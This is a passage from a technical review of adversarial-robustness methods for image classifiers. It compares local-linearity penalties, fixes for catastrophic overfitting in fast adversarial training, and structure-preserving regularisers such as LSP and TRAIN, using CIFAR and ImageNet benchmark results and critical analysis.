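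For confident predictions, low γ gives more protection, because cross-entropy is itself curved. Moving from s = 2 to s = −2 raises the loss to 2.13, while the tangent predicts 0.60. Qin and colleagues generalise this. If a standard quadratic model of the loss is accurate near x, then

| δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | ≤ √( 2γ / p_y )

With γ = 0.02 and p_y = 0.9, the gradient term is at most 0.21, so the loss stays below 0.34 and the prediction cannot change. With p_y = 0.55, the same calculation allows a loss of 0.89, which is enough to change the prediction. Linearity alone can therefore protect images that the network classifies with a good margin, but not those near the decision boundary.

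The experiments also show that γ provides most of LLR's robustness. Without the separate gradient term, LLR's accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

Local linearity also makes attacks that need little computation reliable. If the loss is exactly linear, FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation in one step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM was nearly as effective as 20-step PGD after adversarial fine-tuning. With ε = 4/255, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network. In a similar comparison by Qin and colleagues, accuracy fell by 2.2 points from weak to strong attacks for LLR and by 5.6 for adversarial training. Networks trained with logit pairing had jagged loss surfaces, which caused short attacks to miss adversarial examples. Testers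 therefore still need strong attacks to confirm that the loss is locally linear.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training relies on the loss being nearly linear within the perturbation ball. It uses FGSM examples, which are the worst ones in the ball only if the gradient hardly changes across it. When the gradient starts to vary more, catastrophic overfitting can set in, and the model loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

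Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the event in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball, fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular. FGSM then produced nearly harmless images, and training on them did not restore the network's robustness.

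Starting FGSM from a random point was the standard remedy at the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that it helps mainly by making the average perturbation shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy without a random start, almost the same as the 45.60% with one. The random start only raised the ε at which training failed. Training worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

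The failure occurred even in a network with one layer and four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the failure could not be traced to individual filters.

### GradAlign and the 2022 linearization penalty

GradAlign, the remedy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to FGSM training:

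β · ( 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) )

where η is a random perturbation within the ball. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every radius they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 passes. The search for a worst point disappears, but training must differentiate through the gradients, which makes it about three times slower than FGSM training. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had nothing to fix there.

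The GradAlign penalty depends only on the gradients' directions. In a two-class network whose score is linear in the pixels, the loss gradient always points along the same line, so the penalty is zero even if an attacker can change every prediction. GradAlign is meant to keep the training attack accurate, and the robustness still has to come from adversarial training.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the same departure from linearity as LLR but search for it with a single step. Their method, SEAT, also uses the penalty when generating the training attack. A variant, SEAT-FL, stops the classification loss from falling below a set level. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one network design, with PGD run for 50 steps from ten starts.

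| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes per pass | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 | 80 |
| FGSM, random start | 78.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 | 30 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 | 30 |
| SEAT-FL | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Adversarial training, 7 steps | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 5.4 | 100 |
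| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 | 100 |

SEAT-FL beats TRADES under PGD but not under AutoAttack. Switching to AutoAttack lowers SEAT-FL's accuracy by 5.1 points and TRADES's by 2.6. It also shrinks SEAT's advantage over GradAlign from 2.8 points to 0.2, leaving speed as SEAT's main benefit. Li and Yu put SEAT's training time at 3% of a ten-step method's, but much of this saving comes from training for 30 passes instead of 100. Per pass, SEAT takes about 11% as long as TRADES.

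Simpler penalties may serve the same purpose. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that aligning logits instead of gradients halved GradAlign's training time and gave better results. They then removed the alignment and found that adding noise to the images was enough.

### Fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Differences in architecture and training schedule had made these methods hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, therefore trained more than twenty of them under the same conditions, with three runs each. The multi-step reference is ten-step-style PGD training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the single attack step, LIET (2025) removes label information during training, and ELLE penalises departures from local linearity.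 These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46% | 2,943 s |

GradAlign was stable but no longer worth the extra computation, because noise gave almost the same robustness in about a third of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step training (35,944 seconds against 28,573) and gave less robustness (17.87% against 19.77%).

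Over three runs, ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 25 points, which implies that accuracy in one run was only a few per cent. This failure was hard to see from ELLE's average accuracy under 50-step PGD. A linearity penalty can therefore cause the gradient masking it is meant to prevent, at least when training checks linearity too weakly.

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights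 every 100 batches and found that moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore gave gradient descent almost no signal to reverse the collapse.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. The underlying method penalises the squared difference between clean and adversarial logits, as logit pairing does, and also penalises the logit differences across a batch. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. With resets, mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, which matched the multi-step reference in about half the training time. Four runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. Resetting also doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the running average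 drifts there too.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the attack to the curvature instead of penalising it. Let g be the gradient before the attack step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. Along p, a quadratic loss rises by α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·pᵀHp. If the curvature pᵀHp is negative, the rise is greatest at −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Since g′ = g + αHp, this best step size equals

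α / ( 1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ )

The weight update already computes most of g′, so the estimate takes little extra computation. SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, smooths the ratio over batches and caps the result at 2ε. A ratio of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.04, or about 10/255, and a ratio of 0 gives about 5/255. SORA then gives each pixel value a random step below the limit.

On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at its cap for nearly all of training, so adapting it had little effect. The adaptation mattered on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%. Removing the adaptive limit cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's lead over N-FGSM was smaller, at 18.56% against 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on every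 data set. They found that ELLE also stayed robust on the medical images but needed much more time or memory.

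## Local Structure Preserving: keeping each example's neighbours in place

The linearity penalties compare an image with points inside its own ball, whereas Local Structure Preserving (LSP), the method of Wei and colleagues, compares it with other training images. If one neighbour of an image is twice as far away as another, LSP trains the network to keep roughly that ratio in its representation of the images. Wei and colleagues argue that most defences need so many training images partly because they ignore how the images relate to one another.

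### Two vectors of relative distances

For each training image x, the method takes its k nearest neighbours. Let a_j be the distance from x to neighbour j on the input side, and b_j the distance between the representations, or embeddings, that the classifier computes for them. LSP divides each distance by the sum for that side:

P_j = a_j / (a_1 + … + a_k)

Q_j = b_j / (b_1 + … + b_k)

The penalty is the squared error between the two vectors, summed over the neighbours, and training minimises

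loss(f(x), y) + β · sum over j of (P_j − Q_j)²

Suppose an image has three neighbours at input distances 1, 2 and 5, and the classifier places them at distances 3, 2 and 5. Dividing the distances by their sums, 8 and 10, gives P = (0.125, 0.25, 0.625) and Q = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The absolute differences are 0.175, 0.05 and 0.125, and their squares add up to 0.04875. Most of the penalty comes from the nearest neighbour, which the classifier has placed too far away relative to the others.

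The derivatives of this penalty with respect to the three output distances are 0.039, −0.006 and −0.021, so a small gradient step shortens the first distance and lengthens the other two. The VAT and TRADES penalties, by contrast, only pull outputs closer together. A network can minimise them uselessly by giving every image the same output. Doing so does not minimise the LSP penalty, because all the output distances would be zero and Q would be undefined.

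The penalty requires at least two neighbours, because with only one, P and Q both equal 1 whatever the network does. Adding neighbours also weakens the penalty. With k neighbours, the entries of P and Q average 1/k, so for the same relative mismatch the sum of squares is proportional to 1/k. Keeping the same influence with ten times as many neighbours would take about ten times the weight. Wei and colleagues varied both k and β, but changing k at a fixed β changes the amount of regularisation as well as the size of the neighbourhood.

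### Input distances from a self-supervised network

Distances between raw pixel values are a poor measure of how similar two photographs look, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values without changing its content. Wei and colleagues therefore measure distances between inputs using features from MoCo (momentum contrast), a method for training a feature extractor without labels. MoCo makes the features of two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, similar to each other and unlike those of other images.

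This makes LSP resemble knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. *Relational Knowledge Distillation* (2019) trains the student to reproduce the teacher's distances between examples instead of its individual outputs. It divides every distance by the average distance in the batch, because the two networks' distances may be on different scales if their outputs differ in size. LSP's normalisation has the same effect, and MoCo acts as the teacher. Some of LSP's benefit could therefore come from what MoCo has learned about images, independently of any effect on local smoothness.

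The version for adversarial training uses a memory bank, which stores features computed for training images at earlier steps. Batches alone would rarely supply the right neighbours, since only about one in 40 random batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images includes any of a given training image's ten nearest neighbours. Looking up stored features avoids passing every neighbour through the network again, but the features become slightly out of date as the weights change.

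Once the features are available, computing P and Q takes little arithmetic. If the extractor stays fixed, the neighbours need to be found only once, which for 50,000 images means comparing about 1.25 billion pairs. Training the extractor beforehand and, in the adversarial version, generating the attacks take more computation. LSP without adversarial training doesn't generate attacks, so any robustness it gives would require considerably less computation.

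### Relative distances and the Lipschitz constant

Wei and colleagues justify the penalty with the margin result, under which a smaller local Lipschitz constant L gives a larger safe radius. This justification holds only if keeping neighbours in place limits how fast the output changes with the input.

The penalty alone imposes no such limit. If the input distances are 1, 2 and 5, a network with output distances of 1, 2 and 5 and a network with output distances of 100, 200 and 500 both have a penalty of zero, though the second network's output changes a hundred times as fast. Multiplying all the output distances by a constant leaves Q unchanged, so the gradient of the penalty never acts to reduce their overall scale. This is harmless in distillation, where the scale is a nuisance, but the Lipschitz constant measures that scale.

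Normalising the features, as Wei and colleagues do, partly answers this objection. When every feature vector has length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart. Suppose the neighbours lie at input distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A network with zero penalty could keep those distances in the output or stretch them up to four times, to 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, but no further.

If the penalty is zero and images A and B are each among the other's neighbours, the stretching factor must be the same around both, because the distance between them appears in both of their vectors. The same holds along any chain of mutual neighbours. The factor along the whole chain is then at most 2 divided by the largest input distance between neighbours in it. This limits how fast the output can change from one training image to another, but it assumes a penalty of exactly zero and does not cover points between or beside the training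 images.

The limit also applies to distances between MoCo features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. To get a bound in pixels, the limit must be multiplied by the maximum rate at which MoCo's features change as the pixels change. If the classifier's embedding moves by at most 4 for each unit of MoCo distance, but MoCo's features can move by up to 50 for each unit of pixel distance, the combined bound is 200. Standard MoCo isn't trained against attacks, so nothing keeps this second factor small.

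### Neighbours far outside the ball

Wei and colleagues describe their theoretical argument as asymptotic. It requires training images packed so densely that the distance to a neighbour indicates how the network behaves right next to each image. CIFAR-10 images are nowhere near this dense.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured how far apart neighbouring CIFAR-10 images lie. It gave the images random labels and computed the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. Any given image has a different label from about nine in ten of the others, so this is close to the distance to the nearest image of any kind. It averaged 0.476, about 15 times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a typical image differs from even its closest neighbour by about 121 in at least one pixel value, while the attacker may change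 each value by up to 8.

LSP chooses its neighbours by MoCo distance, but these cannot be closer in pixels than the nearest image in pixels. The other data sets in the experiment gave similar results:

| Data set | Perturbation radius | Average distance to nearest differently labelled image, random labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.902 | 9 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.259 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.476 | 15 |
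| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.485 | 97 |

Near-duplicates are the obvious possible exception. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10's test images have a near-duplicate, mostly in the training set, though none has an exact copy. Even these pairs probably fall outside the ball. In the random-label experiment, most of them would have received different labels, and the smallest distance from any test image to a differently labelled training image was 0.098, three times the radius.

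No realistic amount of extra data would close the gap. If natural images varied in only ten independent ways, the distance to the nearest neighbour would be inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of images. Reducing it from 0.476 to 0.031 would then take about 700 billion times as many images as CIFAR-10 has.

Some years before LSP, Jin and Rinard (2020) raised this problem in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*. They were discussing the penalty of Belkin and colleagues, which also compares training images with one another. They generously assume that each image covers a ball of radius 0.25, about the standard deviation of the pixel values. Even then, covering the whole input space would take at least 2 to the power of 3,072 images, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images could not cover even 16 dimensions. Natural images fill only a small part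 of this space, so the calculation overstates the number needed. But Jin and Rinard conclude that on CIFAR-10 a penalty on distant pairs alone gives almost no information about smoothness.

They also point out that denser data would not be enough. Smoothness across the data is an average property, while robustness depends on the worst point in each ball. An attacker can also leave the surface on which natural images lie. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) note in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the fewer dimensions this surface has, the more directions lead off it.

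LSP can miss such a direction entirely. Suppose a network has two inputs and outputs x₁ + 100·x₂, and the training examples lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0). All the examples have x₂ = 0, so the output distances equal the input distances and the penalty is zero for every example. Yet an attacker who changes x₂ by 0.03 moves the output by 3, which is more than the distance between the first and third examples. Adding more examples along this line would leave the penalty at zero, because LSP only compares the examples with one another.

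Using distances between examples is better justified for a different kind of classifier, one that picks the class of the nearest example. Moving an image by r changes its distance to any other point by at most r. If the nearest example of a wrong class is farther away than the nearest example of the right class, the classifier therefore stays correct for any move smaller than half the difference. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* constructs its theoretical robust classifier from such distances, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust when the training examples are dense enough along the surface the data lie on. These classifiers need far fewer examples than adversarial training does, if adversarial training guarantees correct answers only inside the balls around its examples.

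This protection comes from measuring distances from the attacked image itself at test time. LSP instead trains a network to imitate distances among the training images, and the imitation can fail on an altered image. Using MoCo features adds another difficulty, because distances between them can change sharply when the pixels hardly change. Pixel distances would relate directly to the attacker's limit, but they are less useful for classification because they reveal little about what a photograph shows.

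### Robust accuracy without adversarial training

The hardest test of LSP is training without any adversarial examples. In this setting, Wei and colleagues report robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, of 62.53% under CW, 28.00% under PGD and 15.11% under AutoAttack. The baseline without LSP had a robust accuracy of 2.44% under AutoAttack.

The gain of almost 13 points over the baseline suggests that the penalty helps, since it is difficult for a network to appear robust to AutoAttack without being so. But the network is still only slightly robust, because the radius of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual 8/255. The adversarially trained networks in the same paper keep close to half of their accuracy at 8/255. They are far more robust, since an image that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255.

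The gap between the attacks is a bigger concern. The CW attack is normally at least as strong as PGD on cross-entropy. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the PGD settings that most often worked best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the CW loss. On the LSP network, robust accuracy is instead 34.5 points higher under CW than under PGD.

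A badly configured CW attack or gradient masking could explain this. AutoAttack lowers accuracy nearly 13 points below the PGD result. At a minimum, the CW figure is not evidence that LSP protects 62% of images, and a reader who saw only that figure would overestimate the network's robustness about fourfold.

Croce and Hein also demonstrate a check that would help to separate the explanations. They divided the logits of another defended CIFAR-10 network by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same 100-step PGD attack each time. The attack was ineffective at the original scale but found many more adversarial examples after rescaling. It makes sense to run this check on LSP because LSP does not control the overall scale of distances. The check would detect only masking caused by large logits, and detecting masking caused by a jagged loss surface would need attacks with many restarts.

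The paper's PGD results are also inconsistent. The main experiments, which use squared error as the discrepancy, report 28.00% robust accuracy under PGD, but a comparison of four discrepancies reports 15.87% for squared error. Different settings or a different training run could explain this. If the settings were the same, a second run changed the result by 12 points, almost as much as LSP's advantage over the baseline under AutoAttack.

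The local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steep a network is around an input, tests the theory more directly than robust accuracy does. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* estimated it around test images for several CIFAR-10 networks. The average was 425.71 for an ordinary network, 26.23 for an adversarially trained one and 13.05 for TRADES with β = 6. A low constant did not guarantee robustness. A network trained with a gradient penalty averaged 28.53, close to the adversarially trained one, but kept only 19.15% accuracy under a multi-targeted attack, compared with 42.11%. If LSP works as Wei and colleagues argue, it should clearly lower this constant inside the ball, not just between training images.

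### Robust accuracy with adversarial training

Combining LSP with adversarial training removes the most serious weakness of the argument, because the network now sees altered images and learns directly how to classify points inside the ball. LSP then has the more modest role of an extra regulariser. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wei and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | AutoAttack |
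|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.15% |
| TRADES | 48.99% |
| LSP with adversarial training | 49.26% |

The lead over TRADES is 0.27 points, or 27 of the 10,000 test images. The sampling error of an accuracy near 49% on that many images is about half a point, so the test cannot distinguish the two methods. The 2.11-point lead over plain adversarial training is too large to come from the choice of test images alone. It could still depend on the training run, and Wei and colleagues give no error bars for variation between runs. The choice of checkpoint can matter at least as much. In experiments by Rice's group, early stopping was enough to bring plain adversarial training level with TRADES.

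On the larger WRN-34-10 network, Wei and colleagues' LSP+ variant reached 57.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28.99% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. These results are good, but other methods had already exceeded them. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences tested with AutoAttack, comparable entries with the same architecture and no extra training images include LTD, a form of distillation; LAS-AT, which learns how to set up the training attack; and a method from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*.

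*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced DAJAT, which trains on more strongly altered copies of the images. The LSP paper omits DAJAT from its comparison, although DAJAT appeared about five months before that paper. The table combines the leaderboard's figures with DAJAT's published CIFAR-100 result.

| Method, WRN-34-10 | Year | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
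|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 2019 | 53.08% | – |
| LTD | 2021 | 56.94% | 30.59% |
| LAS-AT | 2022 | 56.26% | 30.77% |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training* | 2022 | 58.04% | 30.35% |
| DAJAT | 2022 | 57.81% | 31.85% |
| LSP+ | 2023 | 57.21% | 28.99% |

LSP+ is within a point of the best CIFAR-10 result here but has the lowest result of the five methods tested on CIFAR-100. DAJAT also had a high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 88.71%. On CIFAR-100, LSP+ is only 0.3 points above the 28.68% that *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* reports for its baseline, which combines TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and averaging of the network's weights.

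These networks differ in training length and other details, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the LSP penalty. It does show that networks could reach this level without a structural penalty. Larger networks and more data have since made a much bigger difference. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy.

### Smaller training sets

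Wei and colleagues also trained on subsets of 10,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. This tests their claim that relations among images can partly make up for having fewer of them. A set of n images has n labels but n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, so in principle the distances provide a lot of extra information.

The Lipschitz argument would not explain a gain on these subsets, because with fewer images the neighbours are even farther apart. It is more plausible that the penalty reduces overfitting by discouraging the network from arranging its training images arbitrarily, or that it passes on what MoCo has learned. In the second case, it matters which images MoCo was trained on. If it was trained on all 50,000, an LSP network trained on 10,000 images would benefit indirectly from 40,000 that were not used to train the networks it is compared with. MoCo needs no labels, so this could still be valuable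 where labels are scarce, but the fair comparison would then be with defences that also use unlabelled images, such as the method of Uesato and colleagues.

Data augmentation is another alternative to LSP. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* reports that DAJAT's improvement over other defences followed a similar pattern on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. Augmentation adds images close to the existing ones, whereas LSP extracts more information from the existing images, so the two might also work together.

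### Independent tests

No other group appears to have published a reproduction of the LSP results. RobustBench's list of 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 does not include LSP, but a network with 57.21% robust accuracy would rank in the upper half. The AutoAttack figures for LSP therefore come only from Wei and colleagues, though AutoAttack's fixed settings leave less room for error than a PGD attack that developers configure themselves.

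Other defences that shape a network's internal representation have done badly in independent tests. On RobustBench, ClusTR, which groups training images into clusters, has 91.03% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A method that restricts where each class may lie in the network's hidden layers has 0.28% under AutoAttack. Neither uses LSP's penalty, so these failures do not refute it, but they show that a network can have a well-organised representation of clean images and still misclassify almost all altered ones.

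Jin and Rinard's alternative replaced distant neighbours with random points at opposite corners of the ball, x + ρ and x − ρ, where every entry of ρ is either ε or −ε. Their penalty compares the network's outputs at the two corners and which of its ReLU units are active there. It needs only two additional forward passes per image and no attack during training. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reported 40% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to their defence. RobustBench gives 1.35% for a network from an earlier version of the work. For one of their later networks, however, a verifier proved that 21% of test images were classified correctly throughout the ball, a figure no attack can lower. Moving the comparison inside the ball can therefore produce some provable robustness without adversarial training. Neither the theory nor the experiments have established this for LSP.

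## Preserving structure across the whole data set

LSP compares each image with its nearest neighbours. Other structure-preserving penalties also compare images that lie far apart, including images of different classes. CIFAR-10 has too many pairs of training images to compare them all, so these methods compare only images in the same training batch. A batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs, so one pass through the data covers about 0.25% of all pairs.

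### The layout of clean images after adversarial training

*Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. It attributes the loss to the way training pulls the features of an image and its attacked copy together. The attacked copy usually lies far from its true class, so the clean image moves away from that class too.

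To test this, they trained CIFAR-100 networks with TRADES at β = 1 to 6 and computed a "topology score" for each. The score is the accuracy of assigning each test image the most common class among the k training images with the closest features. The training and test sets both included clean and attacked images. The score fell as β rose for every k they tried, from 5 to 50.

The *Supplementary Material for Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (2024) gives separate scores for clean images of 77.07% for a standard network, 57.17% for plain adversarial training and 52.57% for TRADES. The networks' ordinary clean accuracies were similar, at 77.39%, 60.44% and 56.50%, as expected, because the vote uses the same features as the network's final layer. The score is therefore largely another measure of the loss of clean accuracy and does not establish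 its cause. Restoring the layout and seeing whether accuracy recovers gives better evidence.

### TRAIN and its reference network

TRAIN (Topology-pReserving Adversarial traINing), developed by Mi and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. A standard network learns from clean images with the usual classification loss. An adversarial network learns with plain adversarial training, TRADES or a similar method, plus a penalty for arranging the images in a batch differently from the standard network. The penalty updates only the adversarial network, so attacked images cannot affect the standard network.

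Let d_ij be the cosine distance between the standard network's features for images i and j, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Let ρ_j be the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour in the batch. TRAIN turns the distances into weights and then into probabilities:

w_ij = 2 − (d_ij − ρ_j)

p_ij = w_ij / (sum over k ≠ j of w_kj)

The value p_ij is the probability that image i is a neighbour of image j. The same steps give q_ij for the adversarial network, whose features come from the attacked copies. The penalty is

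sum over i, j of [ p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij) + (1 − p_ij) · log((1 − p_ij) / (1 − q_ij)) ]

Each bracket is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities, and it is zero when p_ij = q_ij.

Suppose the standard network places three images at distances 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1 from image j. Their weights are 2, 1.6 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22. If the adversarial network places the attacked copies at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, and image j adds about 0.039 to the penalty. Nearly all of this comes from the nearest and farthest images. If the attacked copies were instead at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3, each 0.2 farther away than in the standard network, image j would add nothing, because subtracting ρ_j removes any constant added to all the distances. The LSP penalty does not change when all the distances are multiplied by a constant.

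The weights fall slowly with distance. An image whose features are perpendicular to those of image j still gets at least half the weight of the nearest neighbour, so the penalty depends on the layout of the whole batch. On CIFAR-100, an image shares its class with about one of the other 127 images in its batch on average, so most of the relations TRAIN preserves there are between images of different classes.

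TRAIN and LSP rest on opposite assumptions about ordinary training. Mi and colleagues treat the standard network's layout as worth keeping. Wei and colleagues found that the LSP penalty rose throughout ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and they blame this distortion for the network's poor robustness. The two views are compatible, since a layout can separate the classes well without matching the distances in MoCo's features.

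### Gains in clean and robust accuracy

Mi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the standard network and a WRN-34-10 as the adversarial one. They also combined TRAIN with LBGAT, which trains the adversarial network to match a standard network's logits, and with ECAS, an adversarial training method from 2023. The table gives accuracy without and with TRAIN. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the CIFAR data sets and under 20-step PGD for Tiny ImageNet, whose images they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels.

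| Data set | Baseline | Clean: without → with | Robust: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial training | 86.69% → 88.85% | 48.95% → 50.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain, with LBGAT | 86.55% → 89.42% | 47.27% → 51.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.72% → 87.07% | 53.40% → 54.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, with LBGAT | 80.20% → 86.69% | 53.32% → 54.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECAS | 84.57% → 85.26% | 52.10% → 52.22% |
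| CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial training | 60.44% → 66.39% | 24.81% → 25.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain, with LBGAT | 61.01% → 68.20% | 25.63% → 25.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.61% → 67.47% | 25.94% → 28.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, with LBGAT | 60.64% → 65.40% | 29.33% → 30.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | ECAS | 64.60% → 65.24% | 29.55% → 30.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 38.51% → 41.12% | 13.48% → 16.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES, with LBGAT | 39.26% → 41.53% | 16.42% → 17.09% |

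TRAIN raised both clean and robust accuracy in every row. The gains in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 are large except over ECAS, while most gains under AutoAttack are between 0.1 and 2 points. The paper's headline gain of 6.33 points in robust accuracy is for TRADES on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but it falls to 3.01 points under AutoAttack.

Some of these gains depend on where the baseline came from. Mi and colleagues took most of the TRADES figures from other papers and used a single random seed for their own runs. In a second set of experiments, with a different training schedule and a different published baseline, the AutoAttack gain over TRADES on CIFAR-100 was 1.38 points. With LBGAT added, TRAIN lowered robust accuracy by 0.15 points.

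One test varied the penalty weight β without borrowing baseline results from other papers. On CIFAR-100, TRADES without the penalty had 57.99% clean accuracy and 31.53% accuracy under PGD. Raising β to 20 increased these to 65.28% and 33.90%. Raising it to 50 increased clean accuracy to 66.40% but lowered PGD accuracy slightly, to 33.62%. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore well supported. Adding TRAIN to TRADES lengthened one pass through the data only slightly, from 1,079 to 1,109 seconds.

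### Where TRAIN's gains come from

Mi and colleagues compared TRAIN with other ways of preserving relations, adding each to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100. RKD (relational knowledge distillation) matches absolute distances. CRD (contrastive representation distillation) pulls each image's features towards the reference network's features for the same image and away from those for other images. MCA pulls images of the same class together, using class labels instead of a reference network.

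| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 60.44% | 24.81% |
| MCA | 57.18% | 25.76% |
| RKD | 64.00% | 24.92% |
| CRD | 62.22% | 24.53% |
| TRAIN, penalty also updates the standard network | 62.10% | 25.78% |
| TRAIN, standard network trained beforehand | 65.15% | 24.91% |
| TRAIN | 66.39% | 25.81% |

All the methods that copied a standard network's layout raised clean accuracy. Only the two versions of TRAIN that trained both networks together also raised robust accuracy by more than about a tenth of a point. When the reference was a fully trained standard network, TRAIN kept most of its gain in clean accuracy but lost almost all of its gain under AutoAttack. Mi and colleagues suggest that two networks trained together have more similar features, which makes the penalty easier to minimise. Another possibility is that a reference still in training is an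 easier target early on.

Changing the reference network had little effect. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a WRN-34-10 lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 29.19% to 28.76%. When the adversarially trained network was MobileNetV3, which is much smaller, adding TRAIN to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 5.25 points but robust accuracy by only 0.13. TRAIN mainly recovers clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and its effect on robustness is smaller and less certain.

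### Class clusters in the Adversary Divergence Reduction Network

Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) introduce the Adversary Divergence Reduction Network (ADR) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*. ADR uses class labels to decide which images belong together, and adds three kinds of penalty to adversarial training. The first two act on the features at an intermediate layer.

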